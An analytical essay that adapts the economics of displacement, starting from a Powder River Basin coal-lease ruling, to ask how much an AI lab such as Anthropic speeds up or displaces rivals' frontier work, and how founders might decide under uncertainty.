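Around 2010, the US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning that coal would emit about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or about 6 percent of US emissions in 2008.

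The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to compare the effects of a project with those of not going ahead. The Bureau of Land Management concluded that refusing the coal leases would not appreciably change emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal. E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* describes this "perfect substitution" theory, which is the fixed-slot assumption (*d* = 1), as a recurring argument by federal agencies.

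Two environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). Judge Briscoe held that the assumption was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for overturning an agency's decision. The bureau had given no data on how much coal other mines could produce, how quickly, or at what price. Briscoe added that the assumption would have been irrational even with enough data, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

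The bureau had itself written that the replacement coal would probably cost more. That rules out perfectly responsive supply, so *d* could equal 1 only if buyers ignored the price completely. But a government forecast on which the bureau relied had a scenario in which coal prices were 52 percent higher and coal consumption was 16 percent lower. Dividing one by the other gives a rough *Ed* of 0.3. Other mines would then need an *Es* of 2.7 for *d* to reach even 0.9. (The formula is only approximate here, since it assumes a small change and these mines were a fifth of the national supply.)

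The bureau's main evidence was that demand for coal would keep growing. Briscoe called the step from growing demand to full replacement a "long logical leap". A demand forecast is about how much coal people will want, but *d* depends on how much less they would want if it cost more.

Wyoming, which took the bureau's side, had a better argument. It said the replacement coal would come from the same basin and be just as cheap, which would justify a *d* close to 1. But the bureau had never said this, and its own statements suggested the coal would come from mines elsewhere.

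The ruling is good authority against assuming full replacement without evidence, but it doesn't show that replacement would have been low, because the court did not estimate how much of the coal others would have replaced. The court also didn't require the bureau to use an economic model, and it accepted that an agency may choose the more harmful option if it gives rational reasons. It ordered the bureau to redo the analysis but left the leases in force, partly because companies were already mining three of the four tracts.

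Its legal weight has probably declined. Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that the Supreme Court has since told judges to defer substantially to agencies in these reviews. According to WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), judges should accept choices that fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". An agency that made the same assumption today, with a little more explanation, might win, even though the assumption would be no sounder economically.

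### What carries over to AI

An AI lab's absence would lead rivals to do more only if it left them something extra, such as customers, chips, engineers or investors. People who argue that rivals would have done the missing lab's work because demand is enormous are making the bureau's mistake.

With chips and engineers, the lab is a buyer and not a seller, so the formula turns round. When a lab buys more chips, the price rises, other buyers take fewer and chipmakers produce more. The share that comes from other buyers is *Ed* / (*Es* + *Ed*), which is 0.4 with the original elasticities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the factories are sold out and can't expand, *Es* is 0 and the share is 1, which is why a sold-out chip factory is a good example of the fixed slot. (Some of those other buyers may not be AI developers, in which case rivals lose less.)

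Supply that doesn't respond to price has the opposite effect in the market where labs sell their services. If rivals would run their models at full capacity whatever the price, a new lab's sales displace none of their output. A chip shortage can therefore support a high or low *d*, depending on whether the lab's chips would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

AI differs from oil in other ways too. Oil is fairly uniform and has a world price, so a barrel from one country can replace a barrel from another. AI models differ from one another, and a customer may use several for different tasks, so recycled aluminium is a closer comparison than oil. Labs also don't sell most of their frontier research, so a lab can take its rivals' customers without reducing the research those rivals do.

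The biggest difference is that people can copy ideas. Once somebody burns a barrel of oil, nobody else can use it, but every lab that learns about a better training method can use it at the same time. Copying can therefore push *d* below zero, as with the distillation of Claude, while the formula for oil never gives a negative value. But an oil company can pump only the oil it has rights to, whereas a rival lab could eventually have made most of the same discoveries itself, so copying mainly gives it a head start.

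There is also much less data on frontier AI than on oil. Economists have studied oil prices through decades of shortages and gluts, and their published elasticities are still consistent with displacement rates anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Frontier AI has had only a few years of commercial competition, among a handful of companies whose products change every few months. Even a good study of the AI market would probably leave a range at least as wide.

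## Estimates for AI companies

Economists have measured displacement for oil fields and recycled aluminium, but no published study measures the displacement fraction, *d*, for Anthropic or any other AI lab. There are only a handful of guesses, mostly from arguments on internet forums, about how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of one lab or several. People in the field call the expected time until powerful AI arrives "timelines", so a lab that shortens timelines by three months makes it arrive three months sooner.

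These guesses are opinions, and the ones from 2023 describe an industry that has since changed a lot. But the reasons behind them are still useful, and with a few assumptions one can turn a number of months into a value of *d*.

### Guesses in months and years

In 2023 a forum commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened AI timelines by 3 to 5 months over about nine months. The commenter thought that only OpenAI and Anthropic had deployed models of comparable quality, and that Google hadn't been a serious competitor for some time. Without Anthropic, the commenter argued, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a plainer version of GPT-4. The commenter thought competition had brought both releases forward, and that the effect would compound because each company's new features push the other to find more.

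The commenter's opponent objected to the step from products to technology. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Policymakers would also have started to pay attention later. This is a good objection, so 3 to 5 months is probably too high. The opponent had worried more about acceleration in mid-2022, but thought one more lab made much less difference once ChatGPT had set off a rush of money and talent. If that is right, a lab's *d* can rise over its lifetime even if the lab does nothing differently.

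By 2025 a forum essayist thought that Anthropic's work on automating AI research shortened timelines "at least a little", but not by much. The essayist thought that founding the company had probably shortened them significantly, but that other companies were now racing each other. The essayist still expected Anthropic to put some pressure on OpenAI to release products less carefully, and worried more that Anthropic's public talk of using self-improving AI to gain a lasting advantage would make other companies and countries race in a more hostile way. Both effects belong mostly in the provocation cost, *K*, so the essayist could consistently think that Anthropic barely changes timelines and still does a lot of harm.

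A 2025 comment gives a much larger estimate. The commenter found it plausible that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopping would alone lengthen timelines by 5 to 10 years, because everyone else was following them, pursuing dead ends or not seriously trying. The main example was o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. Plenty of people had been tinkering with that idea, but they put serious resources into it only after OpenAI showed that it worked. Another commenter added that breakthroughs often come from a small team that works on something unpopular until it succeeds.

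The estimate of 5 to 10 years now looks too long. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted by StanislavKrym. Developers that close behind seem unlikely to need an extra decade, even though they might slow down considerably with nobody to copy.

The opposite view dates from a 2023 argument about how much those worried about AI risk had sped up AI by helping to found those same three labs. One commenter thought that even if they had given the field a ten-year head start, a world without them would reach AGI less than four years after ours. The commenter reasoned that video games and other industries would still have paid for better chips. Somebody would eventually have persuaded investors to fund a very large model, and cheap hardware would then have let developers rush through steps that took years in our world.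 Others in the thread put the speed-up at around five years. The commenter also expected people in the alternative world to care even less about safety, and so wasn't confident that the head start had been bad on balance.

On the commenter's figures, the other world recovers at least 72 of the 120 months. That is high displacement over a long period, but it still leaves a delay of up to four years, which could be very valuable.

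The 5-to-10-year and 48-month views differ mainly over what limits progress. If the limit is computing power, somebody else will reach the same point once chips are cheap enough, whichever labs exist. If progress depends on a sequence of ideas that few people would bet on, removing those people delays progress by years. Neither view gives a value of *d* for a single lab. The first commenter thought stopping any one of the three would be significant, but largely as a step towards stopping all of them. With only one gone, the other two could still take over its work.

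Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic wants, as Quartz (2026) reported. This claim doesn't depend on a high *d* and would be true even at *d* = 0. If three labs are level and one stops, one of the others leads, even if neither does any extra work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post makes a similar argument that if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60 percent chance when a rival does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. That comparison leaves out any benefit from reaching the dangerous stage later, so it assumes something close to the fixed slot.

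### Turning months into a fraction

Suppose three equal labs do all the frontier work and an important milestone is 24 months away. Each lab's effort counts as 1, so the total is 3. Without one of the labs, the total is 2 + *d*, where *d* is the extra work the other two do.

The next step assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of total effort, so doubling the effort makes progress about 41 percent faster. Diminishing returns are plausible because labs duplicate each other's work and some experiments take months no matter how many people are waiting for them. The square root is a convenient choice and isn't based on any measurement.

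Without the lab, the milestone takes

24 × √(3 / (2 + *d*)) months

At *d* = 0, reaching the milestone without the lab takes 24 × √1.5, or 29.4 months, so removing the lab delays it by 5.4 months. At *d* = 0.7, it takes 24 × √(3/2.7), or 25.3 months, a delay of 1.3 months.

The calculation also works backwards, from a delay to *d*. If someone believes the delay would be 3 months, the milestone takes 27 months instead of 24, and progress runs at 24/27 = 0.889 of its former speed. Total effort must then be 0.889² = 0.79 of what it was, or 2.37 units. The two remaining labs already contributed 2 units, so they have added 0.37, and *d* is about 0.37.

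The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if the exponent is 1, but adds only 19 percent if it is 0.25.

| Exponent | Delay if *d* = 0 | Delay if *d* = 0.7 | *d* implied by a 3-month delay | *d* implied by a 5-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.6 months | 0.6 months | −0.13 | −0.59 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 months | 1.3 months | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 8.5 months | 2.0 months | 0.56 | 0.33 |
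| 1 | 12 months | 2.7 months | 0.67 | 0.48 |

With an exponent of 1, losing a third of all effort would cause a one-year delay, so a delay of only 3 months means the other labs replaced most of the lost work. With an exponent of 0.25, the same loss would cause a delay of only 2.6 months, even if nobody replaced any of the work. A longer delay is then possible only if rivals also do less once the lab is gone, which makes *d* negative.

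The implied *d* also depends on how far away the milestone is and on the lab's size. If the milestone is 60 months away and the exponent is 0.5, a 3-month delay implies a *d* of 0.72 instead of 0.37. If the lab does a tenth of the industry's work and the milestone is 24 months away, the same delay implies a *d* of −1.1.

Anthropic was a much smaller part of the industry in 2023 than it is now, and most people expected powerful AI to be further off. If Anthropic was doing a tenth of the work and the milestone was 60 months away, the commenter's guess of 3 to 5 months implies a *d* between 0.07 and −0.48. That range fits the commenter's reasoning, which was mostly about Anthropic provoking OpenAI and hardly about what Anthropic built.

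By the same method, the delay is about two and a half years if the three labs do 80 percent of the world's frontier work, the milestone is 24 months away and nobody replaces any of that work. The commenter's guess of 5 to 10 years would require the three to do around 95 percent of the work with almost no replacement, or everyone else to depend heavily on copying them. The commenter evidently believed some mixture of the two.

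The formula pools all labs' effort, which assumes they share everything they learn. If they share nothing, the milestone arrives when the leading lab reaches it alone, and removing a lab can bring that date closer. Take three equal labs again, with *d* = 0.7. The two survivors each gain 0.35 units of effort, so each has 1.35 and reaches the milestone in 24 / √1.35 = 20.7 months instead of 24. A lab that keeps chips and engineers away from its competitors could therefore slow the frontier even while adding to total activity.

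Secrecy also limits how much the loss of a leader can matter. If rivals copy nothing and don't react, removing the leader sets the frontier back only as far as the runner-up. CA23 estimates that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month, so under these assumptions its absence would delay the frontier by less than a month. Real labs keep secrets, but ideas leak through papers, departing staff and the models themselves, so they fall somewhere between the two extremes. I wouldn't put much weight on a *d* inferred from a guess in months unless the person guessing had considered which extreme is closer to reality.

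### Staff, money, customers, chips and ideas

Estimating *d* from what a lab uses and makes may be more productive, because each input or product leaves some evidence of where it would otherwise have gone.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's staff would otherwise have worked for its rivals. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and his account of the race to the top depends on many of them having turned down other companies. Hiring an engineer who would otherwise have trained models at OpenAI raises *d*, though by less than a full person if OpenAI fills the job with someone new to frontier work. But a reputation for safety also attracts people who would otherwise have stayed away from frontier labs. The careers organization 80,000 Hours has recommended that talented engineers work at Anthropic, and some who followed that advice might never have joined a less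 careful lab.

Anthropic could measure much of this by asking its engineers which offers they declined. If 60 of every 100 engineers would have done frontier work at a rival, and rivals filled half of those jobs with people from outside the field, the figure for staff would be 0.3.

The value of *d* also depends on what recruits do after they arrive. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment and related projects. If those people would otherwise be building models for a competitor, the move raises *d*. For example, if a lab has 1,000 frontier staff and its rivals lose the work of 600 people as a result, *d* is 0.6. If 100 of the staff then switch to safety, 900 still do frontier work and the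 rivals still lose the work of 600 people, so *d* rises to 0.67.

The evidence on funding probably supports a lower estimate of *d*. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Without that offering, investors could have bought bonds, or bought Alphabet shares from other investors, which would have given Google nothing extra to spend. Google also hardly needs outside money, since its existing business is "the mother of all cash cows", according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. OpenAI depends more on outside investors and might have gained more. Some of Anthropic's early money came from wealthy people close to the AI safety movement, who would presumably not have given it to a company they thought reckless.

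People disagree about whether Amazon's money would have gone to another start-up. One forum commenter thought it most likely wouldn't, because Anthropic's founders had been responsible for much of OpenAI's early success. Others asked why a new company couldn't have hired people away from the top labs, and pointed out that xAI and Inflection had managed to start up. But one of them suspected that those companies got started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race, which would mean that Anthropic lowered its own *d* by creating competitors.

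Most of Anthropic's customers could have bought something similar elsewhere. Second Thoughts considers the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call, and a customer who can barely choose between two products would presumably switch if one vanished. So most of Anthropic's sales probably displace sales by rivals. The effect on rivals' research is much less clear, partly because a rival that serves fewer customers during a chip shortage has more chips left for training.

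Chips are the best argument for a high *d*, because in a shortage the market formula gives a share near 1. The share should be lower for chips bought under a long-term contract than for chips bought this month, since very large orders placed years ahead encourage manufacturers to build more factories.

Even when one frontier developer sells computing power directly to another, it can be hard to tell how much the buyer displaces its rivals. According to forum commenters in 2026, xAI sells a large part of its computing power to Anthropic. The commenters took the deal as a sign that xAI had no good use for the chips itself. Anthropic displaced nothing by renting them if they would otherwise have sat idle, but it displaced a lot if OpenAI would have rented them.

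Research ideas lower *d* by an amount that depends on how much they leak. The 2025 essayist thought Anthropic leaked fairly little, and knew of nothing much it had revealed about reasoning models before OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach widely known. Since then, attention has shifted to distillation. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes Chinese developers started to fall behind after Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. If so, access to American models had been speeding them up. But GLM-5.3 came so close to Mythos at cyber exploits that the evidence is mixed.

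Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because a lab needs chips, engineers and money together. If rivals have plenty of money and staff but can't get chips, then the chips Anthropic gives up determine how much more they can do, and its investors' other options hardly matter. In 2021 the scarce input was probably people who knew how to train very large models, so *d* depended mostly on what the founders would otherwise have done. If chips are the scarce input now, *d* could well be higher for Anthropic's current work than for its early work. The effect of copying is then subtracted. If the figure for chips is 0.8, and copying lets rivals do extra work equal to 30 percent of the lab's own, *d* is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

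### Did rivals fill the gap?

Labs have held something back several times in 2026, and each case offers a chance to see what rivals did.

Constantin reports that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models during the four-month Mythos delay. Amodei estimates that rivals probably closed much of the distance in that time. They would have done so just by carrying on with their existing plans, in which case the delay caused no extra work and the relevant *d* is 0. Evidence of displacement would be a rival bringing a release forward, or taking on more work, *because* customers couldn't get Mythos, and there is no good public evidence that any did.

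The episode is also evidence only about releases, which are one part of frontier activity. Anthropic still had the models and could use them in its own research. Every competitor learned from its announcement what was possible, and that alone may have encouraged some of them to hurry.

The timing of GLM-5.3 also doesn't show whether its Chinese developers learned from Mythos's outputs or matched it on their own. When Anthropic compared the two models in October, Mythos had been publicly available for four months. A match in May would have been far more informative, because almost nobody outside Anthropic had access to Mythos then.

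OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face breach tests how rivals respond when a different lab pulls back. If displacement were high and fast, Anthropic and Google should have done more during the pause. But the breach alarmed the whole industry, so rivals that wanted to speed up also had a new reason to be careful. OpenAI also kept its engineers and chips, so the pause freed up little for competitors.

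Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run too recently to show how rivals will respond. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic's frontier activity has barely fallen, and rivals have little to replace. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause.

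Even a complete stop of six weeks would be very hard to interpret. In the model with three equal labs and a square root, progress during the stop runs at 82 percent of normal speed if nobody replaces the missing work, which delays the milestone by about eight days. If *d* is 0.7, progress runs at 95 percent and the delay is about two days. An observer would have to detect that six-day difference in an industry where the leading companies are often months apart and release dates move for many reasons. With a four-month stop, the difference is still only about 16 days.

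Records of where resources went would be easier to interpret than release dates. If Anthropic gave up a block of rented chips, for example, the cloud company would know which customer rented them next and roughly how much that customer used them. That would give a direct figure for one part of *d*, without guessing when a milestone would otherwise have arrived.

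## Judging a lab when the fraction is uncertain

Nobody can say whether Anthropic's displacement fraction, *d*, is closer to 0.3 or 0.9, but founders, funders and engineers still have to make decisions. A range of values can be enough for a sensible choice, depending on whether *d* is linked to how dangerous the rivals are, how much the lab could learn before committing, and how much risk it is fair to impose on other people.

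### When the average is enough

The worked example has *L* = 7.5, *R* = 10 and *B* = 1, so the break-even fraction, *d*\*, is 0.65. Suppose *d* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. At 0.9 the net risk is 7.5 − 9 − 1 = −2.5, and at 0.3 it is 7.5 − 3 − 1 = +3.5. The average is +0.5, so founding the lab raises expected risk by half a point.

Putting the average *d* of 0.6 into the formula gives the same answer, 7.5 − 6 − 1 = 0.5. Net risk falls in a straight line as *d* rises, so a *d* 0.3 above the average removes as much risk as a *d* 0.3 below it adds. If *d* were equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, the expected net risk would still be 0.5 points. Someone who cares only about expected risk can therefore ignore the spread, as long as *d* is independent of the other inputs, so that learning its value wouldn't change what they believe about *L*, *R* or *B*.

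The average can be far from the most likely value, though. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that *d* is 0.7 and a 20 percent chance that the lab provokes so much extra work that *d* is −0.3. The lab probably lowers risk, since 0.7 is above break-even. But the average *d* is only 0.5 and the expected net risk is +1.5, so showing that a lab *probably* displaces enough work doesn't show that founding it lowers expected risk.

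### Are the eager rivals also the dangerous ones?

It is questionable to assume that *d* and *R* are independent, because the same facts about rivals can affect both. Suppose *R* is 12 in the world where *d* is 0.9 and 8 in the world where *d* is 0.3. The averages are still 0.6 and 10, but the lab now lowers expected risk slightly. If the pairing is reversed, the lab looks worse than it did under independence.

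| Danger of rivals' work | Net risk at *d* = 0.9 | Net risk at *d* = 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 10 in both worlds | −2.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| *R* = 12 at high *d*, 8 at low *d* | −4.3 | +4.1 | −0.1 |
| *R* = 8 at high *d*, 12 at low *d* | −0.7 | +2.9 | +1.1 |

The lab removes *d* × *R* of risk by displacing rivals, and the average of a product is

average of *dR* = (average *d* × average *R*) + covariance of *d* and *R*

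In the example, *d* is always 0.3 away from its average and *R* is always 2 away, so their covariance is 0.6 if they are always high together and −0.6 if one is always high when the other is low. The formula only adds or subtracts *L*, *B* and the provocation cost, *K*, so only their averages matter, even if they are correlated with *d*.

If the main doubt is about the rivals' character, high *d* goes with high *R*. The eager, unworried competitors Karnofsky describes would make both high. Zarkesh thinks competitors have come to share many of Anthropic's concerns, which would make both lower. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms in a crowded market keep racing even though they expect it to leave them worse off, which is a reason to expect both to be high in such a market. Those firms would probably take whatever a missing lab left behind and use it to go faster.

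The reverse pairing is more likely if the doubt is about the rivals' capacity. A reckless start-up that already uses all the chips and money it can get may be unable to do much more if a competitor disappears, whereas a cautious large company with money to spare could expand easily. The number of rivals might have a similar effect. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, extra players make the competition less reckless. If a crowded field also makes any one lab easier to replace, high *d* goes with low *R*. But in the model Polborn co-wrote a year later with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, more firms make catastrophe more likely, so economic theory hasn't settled even the direction of the link.

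A defender who relies on the favourable pairing needs quite a strong version of it. If *d* is either 0.9 or 0.3, the expected net risk falls below zero only if *R* is more than 3.3 points higher in the high-displacement world. Five points of *R* are the risk from acceleration, which is the same whoever does the work, so the risk from rivals' conduct would have to be about 6.7 in the high-displacement world and 3.3 in the low-displacement one. The defender would therefore have to argue that rivals who would fill the gap are twice as careless as rivals who wouldn't, which could be true.

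### When a longer head start does disproportionate harm

The straight-line formula also assumes that bringing dangerous systems forward by two months does twice the harm of bringing them forward by one. Gan (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In his model, each fixed increase in safety knowledge halves the danger from every later system. In his main scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would take 2.9 months to achieve one halving. Losing one halving to acceleration would make later systems twice as dangerous as they would have been, and losing two would make them four times as dangerous, so doubling the lost preparation triples the added danger.

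In the worked example, acceleration adds 5 × (1 − *d*) points, or 2 points at *d* = 0.6. Suppose instead that it adds 12.5 × (1 − *d*)², which is also 2 points at 0.6 but rises faster as *d* falls. It then adds about 0.1 points at *d* = 0.9 and 6.1 at *d* = 0.3, for an average of 3.1. The expected net risk rises from 0.5 to 1.6, although the average *d* hasn't changed. Uncertainty about *d* now raises the expected risk by itself, because a fall in *d* adds more risk than an equal rise removes.

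This effect is weaker for people who already expect disaster. If the cumulative hazard doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.4, the chance of catastrophe rises from about 10 percent to 18 and then 33, so the second doubling adds more than the first. But if the chance starts at 75 percent, doubling the hazard twice raises it to 94 percent and then 99.6, so the second doubling adds very little.

Whether going faster adds risk at all depends on where the risk comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider risk that comes from making new discoveries, and let the hazard in any given month rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, *ζ* (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the monthly hazard by 2 to the power *ζ*, but it also halves the number of months that a given stretch of progress takes. With no change in policy, the total risk from that stretch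 is therefore multiplied by 2 to the power *ζ* − 1:

| *ζ* | Effect of doubling the speed on total risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% |
| 2 | Doubles |
| 3 | Quadruples |

Acceleration adds risk whenever *ζ* is above 1, but the harm grows more than proportionally with speed only when *ζ* is above 2. Between 1 and 2, each further increase in speed adds a little less harm than the last, and a wide spread in *d* would help slightly.

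In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high, because growth brings protective technology and makes societies willing to pay more for safety. But in the 2024 version they analyse an acceleration of all technology together, and give an example in which risk soars because protection improves on a schedule that faster technology doesn't change. A frontier lab speeds up AI much more than it speeds up legislatures, so its effect is closer to that example than to the general case.

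### What knowing *d* would be worth

In the earlier example, *R* = 10 and *d* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. Founders who know nothing more should stay out, because founding adds half a point of expected risk and staying out adds none. If they could learn *d* first, they would found the lab only if *d* was 0.9, which would cut risk by 2.5 points. Since that would happen half the time, learning *d* before deciding is worth 1.25 points, more than the lab's entire safety benefit.

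A study is worth less if it can give the wrong answer. One that was right 80 percent of the time would be worth 0.65 points, and one that was right 60 percent of the time would be worth only 0.05. Below about 58 percent, a study would be worth nothing, because founding the lab would still be expected to increase risk even after an encouraging result, so the study could never change the decision.

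Learning *d* before deciding can be very valuable even when founding looks nearly neutral. If *R* is 12 at high *d* and 8 at low *d*, founding has an expected net risk of −0.1. Founders who learned *d* first could reach an average net risk of −2.15, so the information would be worth 2.05 points to them.

Waiting can resolve some of the uncertainty. A would-be founder could watch whether chips stay scarce or whether existing companies agree to slow down, but only founding the lab would reveal how rivals react to it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls these learning by waiting and learning by doing. Waiting delays a technology's benefits, while doing may scale up something dangerous that nobody can then scale back. For a regulator who knows less than the company, the paper recommends capping how much the technology can grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence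 comes in, since going slowly now preserves the option of halting later.

That suggests founding a safety-motivated lab in stages. Suppose the founders start with a tenth of the planned work, learn *d*, and then either expand or stop. If all effects scale with size, the result is −2.5 when *d* is 0.9 and +0.35 when it is 0.3, for an average of about −1.1, compared with +0.5 for starting at full size. A small lab might reveal little about *d*, because rivals could ignore it until it was big enough to threaten them. If the founders had to build half the lab before learning *d*, the average would be about −0.4, which is still better than not founding it.

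The case for the staged plan depends on the founders stopping if the news is bad. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, argues that investing in steps creates an option only if the investor also has a credible right to stop, a limited loss and a real decision to make later. If the founders in the example would expand whatever they learned, the expected net risk is +0.5 again. The staged plan lowers expected risk only if there is at least a 32 percent chance that they would stop on bad news.

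In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic went through the stages but showed little sign of a stopping point. The company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all before it settled on staying near the frontier, let alone pushing it. He gradually became disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might leave the company behind. He also notes that it removed a commitment to pause its capabilities work unilaterally under certain conditions. Its current delay to pretraining is evidence that it can still hold back, but a delay of weeks is much easier than staying small for good.

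Anthropic's financial commitments make it harder for the company to stop. Herrera and Kahn report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of that even if it doesn't use it. But many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In its S-1, Anthropic says it must expand its revenue "rapidly" to meet these commitments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), an amended filing in November put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion.

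Suppose Anthropic found out tomorrow that its *d* was 0.3. Leaving its chips idle would barely reduce what it owes under its contracts for them, and shrinking would cut off the revenue it needs to pay. So it would have a strong financial reason to carry on even if it fully accepted the finding. The same contracts may have raised *d* by keeping chips away from rivals, in which case the company gained some displacement but lost its freedom to act on bad news. A founder who wants to keep that freedom has to look for evidence about *d* before signing contracts of this size.

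### Expected risk, worst cases and margins

Founders who can't learn *d* in time still need a rule for deciding. The most obvious is to minimize expected risk, which means founding the lab if the average *d* is above 0.65. Under a more cautious rule, they would consider only the worst plausible case and not found a lab that might raise risk.

Between them is a rule that asks for a margin before anyone imposes risk on other people. Engineers do something like this when they build a bridge to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect. For a lab, one version would require the expected reductions in risk to be at least twice the expected increases. The three rules give different answers as the chance of *d* being 0.9, and not 0.3, goes up:

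| Chance that *d* = 0.9 | Average *d* | Expected net risk | Lowest expected risk | Twofold margin | Avoid the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | +0.5 | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out |
| 65% | 0.69 | −0.4 | Found | Stay out | Stay out |
| 80% | 0.78 | −1.3 | Found | Found | Stay out |
| 100% | 0.90 | −2.5 | Found | Found | Found |

At 65 percent, the expected reductions are 0.65 × 2.5, or 1.6 points, and the expected increases are 0.35 × 3.5, or 1.2 points. The lab is beneficial on average, but its expected reductions are well short of twice its expected increases.

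The rules can give different verdicts only because 0.65 lies between 0.3 and 0.9. If the plausible values ran from 0.7 to 0.9, the lab would be acceptable under all three rules, and if they ran from 0.2 to 0.5, it would be unacceptable under all three. So it makes sense to check, before arguing about how cautious to be, whether any plausible value of *d* would change the sign of the net risk.

Avoiding the worst case is a very demanding rule. Some guesses about Anthropic's *d* are below zero, so the rule would reject a lab with these risks however strong the evidence for high values was. A founder would have to rule out the low values, and raising the average wouldn't help. Gan faces a similar problem with regulation that must work at every plausible productivity of safety research. In his scenario, if regulators can rule out only the lowest productivities, customers lose 13 percent of the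 value of AI services over five years under one policy that guarantees a limit on both danger and delay. If regulators knew that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, customers would lose 4.1 percent under the policy of the same type with the smallest loss.

"Worst case" is also ambiguous. Suppose rivals would do 100 units of work without the lab, and the dangerous rivals are the eager ones, so *R* is 12 at high *d* and 8 at low *d*. Total risk without the lab is 120 points in the dangerous world and 80 in the safer one. With the lab, the totals are 115.7 and 84.1. Someone who wants to avoid *making things worse* should stay out, because the lab might add 4.1 points. But if the goal is to avoid the *worst world*, they should found it, because it reduces risk in the more dangerous world.

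Another approach is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between an action's outcome and that of the best action in hindsight. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this rule to choose limits on AI companies when regulators don't know how well safety research works. With *R* at 10, the worst-case regret is 3.5 points for founding the lab and 2.5 for staying out, so the rule favours staying out. If eager rivals are the dangerous ones, the figures are 4.1 and 4.3, and the rule narrowly favours founding.

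The case for a margin rests partly on fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) suggests that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations must often override it. Without such exceptions, nobody could drive a car. Drivers at least accept the same risk from one another, and nearly everybody benefits from the arrangement. The founders of an AI lab expose billions of people who can't impose a similar risk in return, and offer them mainly a claim that the overall danger will be lower. Those people haven't agreed to the risk and can't check the estimates, so it seems reasonable to ask for more than a bare expected improvement.

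Requiring a margin sometimes means turning down a lab that would have helped. At 65 percent in the table, staying out forgoes an expected reduction of 0.4 points, which leaves the same billions of people exposed to that extra risk. But engineers also use margins to guard against dangers they can't quantify, and a lab has many of those. If its founders have overlooked 0.5 points of added risk from provoking rivals, the expected benefit at 65 percent disappears, while at 80 percent 0.8 points remain.

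The encyclopedia also separates caution, which is about how people act, from pessimism, which is about what they believe. In most decisions pessimism leads people to act more cautiously, as when an engineer who doubts a bridge will hold makes it stronger. But pessimism about competitors can lead the founder of a safety-motivated lab to act less cautiously, because it gives them a stronger reason to enter the race. Such a founder can feel cautious while taking on more risk than the evidence supports.

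### Zarkesh on thinking badly of competitors

Zarkesh thinks something like this has happened at Anthropic. The company pushes the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He worries that the company therefore has a built-in reason to keep thinking badly of what its competitors intend, particularly OpenAI under Sam Altman. If the company came to think better of them, its own acceleration would be harder to defend.

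Zarkesh thinks the incentive is also personal. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm, and a low opinion of the alternatives makes that possibility easier to ignore. He says he didn't appreciate how much of his own reasoning was motivated until he had left.

In the formula, a low opinion of rivals raises *R*. Suppose the rivals' conduct risk is really 3 points, but people inside the lab believe it is 5. They would then use an *R* of 10 and a break-even fraction of 0.65, when the true figures are 8 and 0.81. If *d* is 0.7, they would think the lab removes half a point of risk when it actually adds 0.9 points.

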